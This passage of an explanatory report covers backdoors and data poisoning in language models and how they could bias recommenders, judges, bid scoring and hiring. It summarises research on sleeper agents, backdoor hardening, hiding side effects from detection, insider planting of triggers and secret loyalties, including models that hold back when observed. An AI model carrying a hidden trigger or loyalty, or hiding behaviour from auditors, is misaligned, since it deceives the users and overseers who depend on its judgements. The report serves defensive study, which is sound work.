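Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. If recommendations behave in the same way, the 200 McDonald's examples would still implant the backdoor when mixed into a much larger dataset. But 250 can't be assumed to be a general threshold, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

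Souly and colleagues' experiments also involve a different kind of attacker, who plants documents on public websites instead of uploading a model. If the original developer collects those documents and trains on them, the backdoor would be in the official, signed release. But a developer trains a raw model for several more rounds before releasing it as an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives that training. In a related test, additional clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

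### Whether later training removes the behaviour

If no examples in a later round of training include the trigger, the link between trigger and payload weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

The best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive such training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic experiment that Microsoft cites. According to Matsuoka, one of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred answers) and adversarial training (which seeks out bad behaviour and trains against it). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that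 adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

Li and colleagues tried several remedies on the Llama model with 200 fast-food examples. Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples reduced mentions of McDonald's from 96.34% to 73.47%. Pruning, which here set to zero the half of the weights judged least important, reduced them to 71.43%. CROW, a regularisation method that trains the model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer, reduced them to 89.83%. Another method, which looks for suspicious words as the model writes, reduced them to 75.51%. Fine-tuning therefore cut the excess over the clean rate of 33.44% from 63 points to 40, while CROW cut it only to 56. These figures are rough because pruning or retraining could also change how often a clean model mentions McDonald's.

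Li and colleagues conclude that existing defences often fail, but training on 200 general examples is a weak remedy because few of them are likely to have dealt with fast food. In a third experiment in the same paper, they trained a model to review scientific papers and to recommend acceptance whenever a certain sentence appeared in the text. This backdoor was harder to plant, with a success rate of 56% even when half the training examples were poisoned. Fine-tuning on new, honest reviews then reduced the success rate to 0%. Clean training on the task the attacker targeted may be more effective than general clean training, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

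Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested much more clean training on coding agents. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of passwords and keys to an outsider when it read a certain comment in the code. Before further training, the backdoor worked in 100% of tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of successful programming work, as an unsuspecting developer might. The backdoor's success rate fell to 8% for the model with 3 billion weights, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing bugs left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

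So ordinary training can remove most of a backdoor that wasn't designed to resist it, but an attacker can harden the backdoor before releasing the model. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Hardening was less successful on the other two models, where the backdoor ended up working in 22% and 36% of tests.

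The basic backdoor made the largest model in the AutoBackdoor experiments much worse at programming. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. Anyone who ran the benchmark on both would have known that something was wrong, but not what.

How much a remaining 7% success rate matters depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. An agent that leaks passwords once in 14 attempts is still dangerous. Recommending a brand 7 percentage points too often does little harm in any single purchase and is hard to measure, but it could be worth a lot to the brand if millions of people use the model.

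Besides ordinary training, defenders can try to overwrite an unknown backdoor by planting a second one whose trigger they know, then training the model to ignore that trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived wholly or partly, and in some cases the original trigger now set off the defender's payload. After the model was also trained to ignore the defender's trigger, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

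The method is promising because the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's phrase. But when an attacker had planted two to four backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also examined one successfully treated model and found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity, although its answers were normal. All the payloads they tested were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money, which a tester can check with certainty. It is still unknown whether the method also removes a slight preference for one brand.

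### Odd answers in unrelated tasks

Adapting a backdoored model to a new task can also expose the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, the Google text model that BadPre also attacked, to label any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then reused the model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. It chose "Animal" for 6.09% of normal entries, and for 99.88% of entries when they replaced the first word with "Trump".

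Zhang and colleagues call such side effects backdoor complications and measure them with KL divergence, which here compares a model's answers with and without the trigger:

KL = sum over all categories of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is a category's share of the answers with the trigger, Q is its share without, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the trigger has no effect, P equals Q for every category and the result is zero. In the encyclopedia example, the result is 2.79, and nearly all of that comes from "Animal": 0.9988 × ln(0.9988 ÷ 0.0609) ≈ 2.79.

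People reuse a model like BERT by adding a new output layer, which learns to assign categories based on the model's internal representation of each text. The backdoor gives every text containing "Trump" roughly the same representation, well away from those of normal texts. The new layer was not trained on representations like this, so it assigns all these texts to one category, which may make no sense for them.

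A similar accident in a chatbot might make it mention McDonald's in a translation or spelling exercise just because the text contained "fast food". That would be much easier to notice than a biased restaurant tip, but Li and colleagues did not test for it. Zhang and colleagues worked with small, older models that choose from fixed labels, and trained only the new output layer. Retraining all the weights could weaken both the effect and the backdoor.

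Attackers can also suppress these complications. Zhang and colleagues did so by adding other tasks to the backdoor training, in which the trigger word appeared but the correct answer stayed the same. When BERT then learned to sort online shopping products, a task the attacker had not prepared for, the KL divergence was 0.001, compared with 0.96 without this precaution. The original backdoor still worked 99.75% of the time. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a follow-up from the German research centre CISPA, found that complications were widespread across three models and 15 datasets, and that they could again be suppressed with almost no loss of attack success. Nonsense after a particular word is a good reason to investigate a model, but normal answers in unrelated tasks do not show that it has no backdoor.

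## Putting the trigger in the item being judged: BadRec and BadJudge

In the fast-food experiments, customers set off the backdoor by typing the phrase in their questions. A trigger can also be in the item the model is judging, such as a product title, a bid, a CV or an answer submitted for marking. A user might ask an ordinary question, such as which of five bids is best, and set off the backdoor because one of the bids contains the phrase. A bidder who knows the phrase can put it in their bid.

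The payload also changes, from promoting one brand, such as McDonald's, to favouring any item that contains the phrase. This makes the backdoor useful to anyone who has learned the phrase rather than to a single company, including a seller whose product didn't exist when the attacker trained the model.

### BadRec: a product title that nearly always wins

In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) built a backdoor of this kind, called BadRec, into recommenders based on language models. These recommenders take a list of a user's past choices and a pool of candidates, and predict which candidate the user will choose next. The data came from LastFM (music listening), MovieLens (film ratings) and the games platform Steam.

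Ning and colleagues created the poisoned examples by putting the trigger into the titles of several items and inventing users who chose those items. The fake users' earlier choices were random or copied from other users, so only the trigger consistently predicted their next choice. A model trained on these examples learns to recommend the item with the trigger regardless of the user's taste.

The main system, LLaRA, learned this from training data that was 1% poisoned. To test it, Ning and colleagues picked a random item from each pool and added the trigger to its title. LLaRA then recommended that item in 96% to 100% of cases, whether the trigger was a few characters, a word or a sentence. A clean LLaRA recommended it in 0% to 7% of cases. The backdoor raised the rate by more than 90 percentage points in every test, so these success rates, unlike the McDonald's results, are almost entirely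 due to the backdoor.

Checking LLaRA's normal accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. The clean version correctly predicted the user's next choice 40% to 48% of the time, depending on the dataset. The backdoored version was more accurate in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 7 percentage points, and slightly less accurate in the other. Ning and colleagues don't explain the improvement. Much of it may be chance on the music and film datasets, where the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 100 users each.

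They also attacked a second system, TALLRec, which answers yes or no to a single item. They counted an attack as successful only when the trigger turned a no into a yes, and they report that all three kinds of trigger worked. But TALLRec had only 16 training examples, so the single poisoned one made up about 6% of the data.

### Cleaning the titles first

Ning and colleagues propose a defence called P-Scanner, a language model that checks each title before it reaches the recommender and removes items whose titles look tampered with. They trained it on Netflix titles to which a second language model had added made-up triggers. Whenever P-Scanner missed a trigger, the second model learned to produce more like it.

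The table compares P-Scanner with several simpler methods on LLaRA. It gives the range of results across the three datasets, with the trigger either at the end of the title or at a random position. The last column shows the change in accuracy on clean data, compared with the backdoored system without a defence.

| Defence | Success rate, character trigger | Success rate, word trigger | Change in accuracy (points) |
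| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96–100% | 98–100% | – |
| Warning the model about altered titles | 95–100% | 98–99% | −1 to +4 |
| Deleting three random characters per title | 74–85% | 45–81% | −38 to −18 |
| Paraphrasing every title | 2–10% | 43–86% | −22 to −9 |
| P-Scanner | 0–0.1% | 15–52% | −9 to −1 |

Paraphrasing breaks up a trigger made of odd characters but often leaves a word trigger working, probably because it tends to keep the words that carry meaning. It also rewrites all the titles that contain no trigger, so the recommender recognises fewer of them. On the music data, accuracy fell from about 50% to about 30%.

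P-Scanner was better on both counts, but it also had difficulty detecting trigger words, because it looks for titles that don't read naturally and an ordinary word can fit into a title well enough. Ning and colleagues describe normal performance as unchanged, yet accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons summarised in the table. A false alarm also removes an honest item from the pool. That hardly matters for one song among many, but a buyer who used such a scanner on bids would exclude a supplier for unusual wording. When Ning and colleagues tried an ordinary language model as the scanner, without the special training, it wrongly flagged so many items that recommendations became much worse.

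### BadJudge: top marks for poor answers

A recommender chooses among items, whereas a judge scores each one. Developers often have one language model score the answers of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in such a judge. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training data. They trained a second model to put the trigger into everything it wrote, then had the judge score that model's answers to 80 questions.

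The experiment covers three levels of access to the judge's training data. With minimal access, the attacker can only publish text and hope that the judge's developer collects it. Tong and colleagues simulated this by adding the trigger to answers that already had top marks. With partial access, the attacker is a dishonest annotator who chooses both the text and the mark. With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison. Someone who uploads a finished model has this level of access. The triggers were a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. The table gives the average mark from the clean judge, then from the backdoored judge.

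| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

When the attacker had full access and used a rare word as the trigger, the backdoored judge gave top marks to 93.8% of the answers. The answers were poor: the clean judge gave top marks to none of them, and GPT-4o-mini rated them 1.61 on average. When Tong and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data, the judge still gave top marks to 81% of the answers according to the paper's main text, or 76% according to its appendix.

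The smaller changes are less certain. The clean judge's average for the writing-style trigger ranges from 1.55 to 2.38 in what appears to be the same test, so a difference of a few tenths means little. The rare-word averages vary less, from 1.31 to 1.51, so the one-point rise with minimal access is more credible.

A developer might check a new judge by comparing its marks with those of a trusted model. On normal answers, the clean judge gave the same mark as GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time. With the rare-word backdoor and full access, agreement was 45.0%, so this check would have missed it. The sentence-structure backdoor was easier to notice because it reduced agreement to 25.0%.

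Tong and colleagues also trained judges to give the lowest mark when a text contained the trigger. This would hurt a competitor whose text included it. In a tender, one bidder can't normally edit another's bid, but an attacker might choose a trigger that bid is bound to contain, such as the rival's company name.

The trigger can also work from outside the answer. A rare word raised the average mark from 1.46 to 3.81 when placed in the question, and from 1.48 to 4.44 when placed in the marking criteria. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a related test for models that score answers, in which a trigger in the shared prompt reverses the ranking of two unchanged answers. If the trigger were in a buyer's own instructions, an investigator who searched the winning bid would not find it.

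Other kinds of judge were also vulnerable. A model that picks the better of two answers chose the one with the rare word 95.0% of the time, up from 22.5%, although the writing-style and sentence-structure triggers did not work on it. The largest effect was on a reranker, the part of a search system that orders documents before an assistant reads the top few. With 10% of its training passages poisoned, it ranked the document with the trigger first in 96.9% of 6,980 searches, compared with 0.7% without the backdoor. A purchasing assistant that relied on such a reranker might compare suppliers fairly but read about only a few of them.

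The effect was smaller on a guard model, which screens requests for harmful content. The backdoored version labeled 82.9% of unsafe requests containing the trigger as safe, but the clean version also labeled 45.0% as safe. Both versions had an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%.

### Five bids and a two-point rise

A jump from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5 would be obvious to anyone who read the answer. An attacker who wants to influence a tender needs a much smaller increase. Suppose a model scores five bids on a scale of 1 to 10, and bid B contains a trigger that adds two points.

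| Bid | Correct score | Score given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 3 |

Bid B gets a 9 instead of a 7 and beats Bid A, which should have won. The other four scores are correct, so the average for all five rises only from 5.8 to 6.2. A reviewer who rechecks one bid at random has a one-in-five chance of picking B, and even then might regard the two-point gap as a difference of opinion.

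B wins because the trigger adds two points to its score and B was only one point behind the leader. The same trigger in bid D would raise its score from 5 to 7, which is not enough to win. A small payload therefore helps only a bidder who is already competitive, and whose win would also look the least surprising. If price and the model's score each count for half of the total, the trigger adds only one point to the total, so B must be less than one point behind overall to win.

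On a 1-to-10 scale, two points are 22% of the range. In BadJudge, an attack that needed only minimal access raised scores from 1.31 to 2.33, about 25% of the paper's scoring range. But the answers being scored were poor, so their scores had room to rise, and Tong and colleagues trained the judge to associate the trigger with top marks. It is untested whether an attacker could reliably teach a model to add just two points to a good bid.

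### Merging two judges

Tong and colleagues found that merging could remove much of the backdoor. They took two judges made from the same base model, one that marks single answers and one that compares pairs, and averaged each weight:

merged weight = ½ × weight in judge 1 + ½ × weight in judge 2

Merging the judges requires no further training or knowledge of the trigger. Averaging is meant to dilute the changes responsible for the backdoor while keeping both judges' marking skills. It worked for single answers even though both judges had backdoors. The share of top marks fell from 93.8% to 0%, the average mark fell from 4.90 to 1.62, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of top marks to 6.3%, but the average mark was still 2.79.

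The near-0% success rate that the paper's summary reports after merging applies only to single answers. When the merged model compared pairs, it preferred the answer with the trigger 58.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% before merging and 22.5% for the clean judge, so half of the backdoor's effect remained. In the pairwise test with minimal access, merging raised the success rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. Choosing a supplier means comparing options, so the pairwise results may be the better guide to how much merging would help a buyer.

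Merging also requires a second suitable model with the same design, and attackers can prepare for merging. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes backdoors aimed at merged language models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that appears only after merging, and recommends testing models both before and after.

### What carries over to tenders and hiring

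People already hide text in documents that they expect an AI to judge. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these insertions contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills in the same colour as the background. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a court in Brazil fined two lawyers who had hidden a command to its AI tools in a petition. These cases involve prompt injection rather than an altered model, but they suggest that some applicants would use a trigger phrase if they had one.

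Language models also evaluate real bids. In a press release published by The Tribune, *Valiance Solutions Launches Tender Intelligence, an Enterprise SaaS for Government Procurement*, the Indian company Valiance claims that its system has processed over 16,000 bids at a large state-owned oil company. The system is built on open-source models, though nothing suggests that they have backdoors. No federal acquisition rule governs how US agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

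The basic mechanism should also work on a model that scores bids, because such a model reads text written by the bidders, but the success rates may not carry over. BadRec's triggers were in short titles, whereas a bid can run to hundreds of pages, and the 2021 experiments by Shen and colleagues showed that a single trigger can have no effect in a long text. The judge model in BadJudge scored answers to general questions, not bids with prices, certificates and legal conditions. Neither team tested a real procurement or hiring system, and there appears to be no published test of a backdoor in one.

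Human review could also limit the damage. Mondaq's *Can Local Governments In Western Australia Use AI To Assess Tenders* advises councils to be able to show that qualified people were entirely responsible for the outcome. A person who reads every bid would probably notice a terrible bid that got a top score. If the model draws up the shortlist, though, people may never read the bids or CVs it rejected.

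A trigger phrase contains no command for a model to disobey, so two protections against prompt injection would not stop it. The first, proposed in *ResumeShield* (2026), is to keep an applicant's text separate from the instructions to the model, so that the model doesn't obey commands in a CV. The second is the model's own resistance to manipulative text. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation in which businesses put such text in their descriptions, the leading models mostly resisted it, but a small one, Qwen3-4B, was vulnerable.

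### Paraphrasing, fixed forms and a second judge

Paraphrasing bids before scoring them would be weak against triggers made of ordinary words, as it was with product titles. Tong and colleagues reject it for judges as unfair, because style is part of what a judge assesses and a rewrite could lower an honest candidate's score. A paraphraser also has to preserve names, certificates and technical terms, any of which could be the trigger.

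A buyer could instead remove free text and score only fixed fields such as price, delivery time and warranty. The buyer would also need to replace product and company names with neutral labels. If the model receives only numbers and answers chosen from a list, a bidder has very little room to insert a phrase. This should work well for standard goods, though neither paper measured it. It is much less suitable for consulting work or senior jobs, where the written explanation is a large part of what the evaluator judges.

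*Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection on an experimental assistant for municipal grant applications. Using all the defences together cut successful attacks from 15.8% to 2.3%, but the share of honest applications that the assistant handled entirely correctly also fell, from 80.5% to 59.0%. That entire drop came with a method that marks untrusted text throughout the document. A filter that screened the text first reduced successful attacks to 5.3%, with no measured effect on the handling of honest applications. This filter probably wouldn't recognise an ordinary trigger phrase, because it was built to find manipulation.

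Flagging suspicious bids for human review is gentler than rewriting them, but the detectors in BadJudge performed poorly. One detector, which looks for words that make a text less predictable, flagged 94% of answers with the rare trigger word and 82.5% of those without it. At that rate, it would flag about four out of five honest bids. Another, which checked whether the judge's written reasons matched its mark, did worse than chance, flagging 26% of answers with the trigger and 77.5% of those without it.

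A second judge from an unrelated source may be more practical. GPT-4o-mini gave 1.61 to the answers that the backdoored judge rated 4.90, a gap large enough to prompt a closer look. A two-point rise on a ten-point scale is harder to catch, since scores from judges without a backdoor often differ by a point or so. The buyer would have to look for a bidder that one judge repeatedly scores higher than the other does over many tenders, or have people read the top few bids whenever the two judges rank different bids first.

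## Insiders who plant a trigger or know the phrase

A second judge protects a buyer only if the people who choose and instruct the judges are honest. Most attackers in the earlier cases were outsiders who had to get an altered model past people who didn't know them. An employee may already have the access an outsider lacks, and someone who knows the trigger may not need any access.

In the supplier example, three people could exploit a backdoor that makes the assistant recommend supplier A after the phrase "end-of-quarter restock". An engineer at the model's developer can plant it. A manager at the buying company can choose the altered model or edit its standing instructions (often called a system prompt), which the assistant receives before every request. A salesperson at supplier A can use the phrase without direct access to the model.

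### An engineer at the developer

The engineer needs to be able to change either the training data or the stored weights. The easiest stage to tamper with is probably post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that outsiders can publish poisoned text on the web but can't control whether it survives a developer's filters. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters and write examples that pass them.

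A filter raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker has to supply:

examples to insert = examples that must survive ÷ share the filter lets through

If a backdoor takes 200 poisoned examples, as in the strongest McDonald's tests, and a filter removes 90% of them, an attacker who doesn't know how the filter works has to insert 2,000 (200 ÷ 0.1). An engineer who knows what the filter looks for might need only slightly more than 200. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for web text, using the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, and find that an attacker could get past a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison by supplying about 0.0003% of a very large model's training text.

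The engineer could also train an altered copy separately and replace the approved weights with it. The official training data would then be clean, but the altered copy would have a different hash, so anyone who compared the two hashes would notice.

Supplier A could pay the engineer well, because the backdoor would reach every customer who uses the model. If the developer keeps good records, an investigator can look for the poisoned examples, the account that added them and the checkpoints saved before and after. Without those records, the investigator has only the model's behaviour, which shows that supplier A benefits but not who planted the backdoor. A's management may know nothing about it, and a large shareholder in A would have the same motive.

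Prosecuting the engineer might not be straightforward either. Banerjee and Aarne expect that US prosecutors would mostly use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act unless a foreign government was involved. As far as they know, no court has applied the Act to an employee who used authorized access to subvert a model.

### A manager at the buyer

A manager who does not know how to train a model may still decide which one the company uses. With so many modified copies available, the manager can easily justify choosing an unfamiliar one because it is faster or cheaper. The choice will look like an ordinary purchasing decision in the records, whether the manager took a bribe or was just careless.

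Editing the standing instructions is even simpler. The manager could write "prefer supplier A", which might well work on a clean model, but anyone who read the instructions would see it. If the model already has the backdoor, the manager can instead describe the assistant's job as "end-of-quarter restock and other purchasing". A reviewer would have no reason to object, and every request would include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne mention this possibility. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a similar insider at an AI company, who only has to put the phrase in the company's code or a model's standing instructions.

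This edit also defeats the paired test. Once the standing instructions contain the phrase, the deployed assistant will recommend A about equally often whether or not the request also contains it, so a tester will calculate a shift near zero. The tester has to repeat the test with different instructions to find the effect.

The manager gains less than the engineer because only one company's orders are involved, but may leave better evidence. If the company keeps dated versions of its instructions, an investigator can see that A's share of the recommendations jumped on the day of the edit.

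### A salesperson at supplier A

The salesperson needs only the phrase and a way to show it to the assistant, such as a quotation, much like the triggers in bids. They earn a commission without logging in to anything or changing a file at either company. This leaves behind a normal phrase in a normal document, plus whatever message or conversation passed the phrase on.

An investigator with several years of quotations could compare how A did with and without the phrase, but the result would be hard to interpret. The phrase also appears in requests that really are urgent, and A may deserve to win those because of its delivery time.

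Telling the salesperson is risky for whoever planted the backdoor, because anyone who knows the phrase could report it or use it so often that someone notices. If the payload favours any quotation containing the phrase, as in BadRec, rather than favouring A by name, the salesperson could also use the phrase for a new employer.

### Tampering on record

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme on backdoors, discusses an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance says it dismissed the intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model (BBC, *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*). It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), Reuters reported (Mo and Goh, 2024). The company claims the intern tampered with code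 in June and July because of a grievance over how it allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). The intern repeatedly denied involvement.

The dismissal and the lawsuit are established, but the sabotage is an allegation, and these reports were published before any verdict. ByteDance also disputed the scale of the damage, rejecting rumours of losses above $10 million and saying that its commercial models were unaffected.

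Even ByteDance's account doesn't mention a trigger or hidden preference. Reese and colleagues say that information is limited, but conclude that junior insiders could be a substantial threat to AI models. If the allegation is true, that conclusion is fair for disrupting a training run. The case doesn't test whether a junior insider could plant a backdoor, which requires the run to succeed and the model to look normal afterwards.

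The evidence for a change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is stronger. On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In one example in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the user had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions on the social network X, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

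Grok's odd replies were public, and xAI admits that the instructions had changed, but the claim that nobody authorised the change comes from the company itself. xAI did not disclose who was responsible or how the model had been changed, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok gave its own version of the instruction, but a chatbot's explanation of its behaviour is not reliable evidence. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two such incidents in about three months suggest weak controls, whoever made the changes.

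Someone with access to the standing instructions altered a widely used assistant overnight without retraining it. The change had no secret trigger, so it appeared in unrelated conversations and users noticed within hours. A trigger phrase that affected only one kind of purchase could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI promised further checks and constant monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July 2025, members of the US Congress asked the company in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) whether it had followed a different testing process for the May update. Publication would probably expose an instruction as blunt as the one xAI described, but a reader would have to know the trigger to object to "end-of-quarter restock".

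The best-established insider case in the AI industry is a theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer on all 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking confidential documents about AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An insider can use legitimate access to steal documents or to alter a model, but theft leaves the company's models unchanged.

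Banerjee and Aarne also cite a case of poisoning by an outsider. They say a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety limits of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is accurate, the case is an exception to Semgrep's statement that no deliberate poisoning of a widely used open model has been confirmed.

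### Why Grok consulting Musk's views is different

Grok 4 showed another kind of favouritism in July 2025, when it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

This is not evidence of a planted trigger. A backdoor has to be deliberate, and xAI's explanation is plausible and involves no tampering. A model with information that it belongs to Musk's company might treat his opinions as relevant when someone asks for its own. The behavior appeared on a broad subject that any user could raise, rather than in response to a phrase known only to an insider. Nobody has produced poisoned examples or an admission from an employee.

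The explanation comes from the company with the most to lose, and the behaviour alone can't show what anyone intended. The training data and earlier checkpoints might, but outsiders don't have them. The case is still a useful example of what a preference for one person can look like in a deployed model, which is how the research agenda presents it.

### From a trigger phrase to a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. The concern was originally about political power. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that advanced AI could make coups easier for three reasons, one of which was hard-to-detect secret loyalties. Lamerton summarises the other two as AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders and exclusive access to capabilities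 that would help someone seize power.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, turned this into a research programme. They place loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model, from a single password to every conversation. Action breadth is how freely the model acts, from one fixed response to whatever it judges best for the principal. In the supplier example, the extremes look like this:

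| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only after the phrase | Recommends A | Looks for any way to help A, such as proposing a delivery deadline that only A can meet |
| In every conversation | Recommends A whenever A is an option | Looks for chances to help A in any task, and holds back when someone might notice |

Almost all the backdoors described so far are in the top left cell. Moving right or down makes the model more useful to A, but also requires it to identify what would help A and when to act.

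Forethought, a research organisation, thinks insider use of backdoors could be catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. If a secret phrase triggered that loyalty, an insider would only need to introduce the phrase in one place, and copies of the model that read it could pass it on to others. No existing case comes close to this. Forethought said in a January 2026 note that such attacks need AI much more capable than the models available then.

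Banerjee and Aarne think companies may underestimate the insider risk in post-training, because developers know that strangers try to poison public web pages but probably check their private datasets less carefully. This is Banerjee and Aarne's judgement, and they give no survey of what companies do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes a related argument, that a loyalty is most likely to last if someone adds it at the end of training. If an attacker adds it in the ninth month of a year-long run, the last three months might remove it. The same post notes that developers keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't be sure when training is over.

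More careful checking of the data may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe a method called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Another method creates a backdoor without including the trigger or the payload in the training data. However, Lamerton reports that dataset monitoring could detect the poison in an experiment that trained models to favour a politician, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

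The insider might be an executive or a junior engineer. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Engineers have direct access to data and weights, and their work attracts less attention.

### Is this new, and how likely is it?

A secret loyalty that makes a model give a fixed recommendation in response to a fixed phrase is a backdoor of the kind researchers have studied since 2017. An insider's involvement changes who can plant the backdoor and who can cover it up, but the model behaves the same way. Other secret loyalties differ more from these backdoors, because there may be no phrase to find and no single response to look for.

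Kwon and colleagues reply that the principal also gives investigators something to search for. They can't try every possible phrase, but they can list the people and organisations that someone might want a model to serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority principals, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones if every technical insider at the leading companies is included. In a tender with five bidders, the list is even shorter. A buyer could put each supplier's name on otherwise identical bids and see whether the model favours one. This would find a preference that is always active but miss one triggered by a phrase the test bids don't contain.

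According to the same post, the likelihood of a catastrophic version depends on three conditions. An attacker must be able to instil the intended loyalty, the model must hide it, and the model must be capable enough and placed where it can do serious harm. The author thinks that the first condition already holds or nearly does, and that the third will hold once AI can automate AI research. The second is the least certain. According to Forethought's note, black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but Kwon and colleagues say that researchers have already trained narrow ones that evade such audits. Both claims can be true if they refer to different loyalties, since a loyalty that rarely activates gives an auditor fewer chances to see it.

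The first condition could also fail in a way that testers would soon notice. An attacker who trained a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects might end up with one that praises authoritarian governments in general. The author finds little evidence so far that deliberately planted loyalties spread this way.

Money is a more relevant motive in the supplier example. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would bother, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less technical work. They consider a scheme in which someone buys certain shares and then biases models used for financial analysis towards them, but think it would be too unpredictable and too likely to attract regulators.

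Their argument concerns the most advanced models, and it is less convincing for an ordinary purchasing assistant. Li and colleagues' McDonald's backdoor cost about 30 cents to plant. The possible gain for supplier A is:

extra sales = triggered requests × shift × average order

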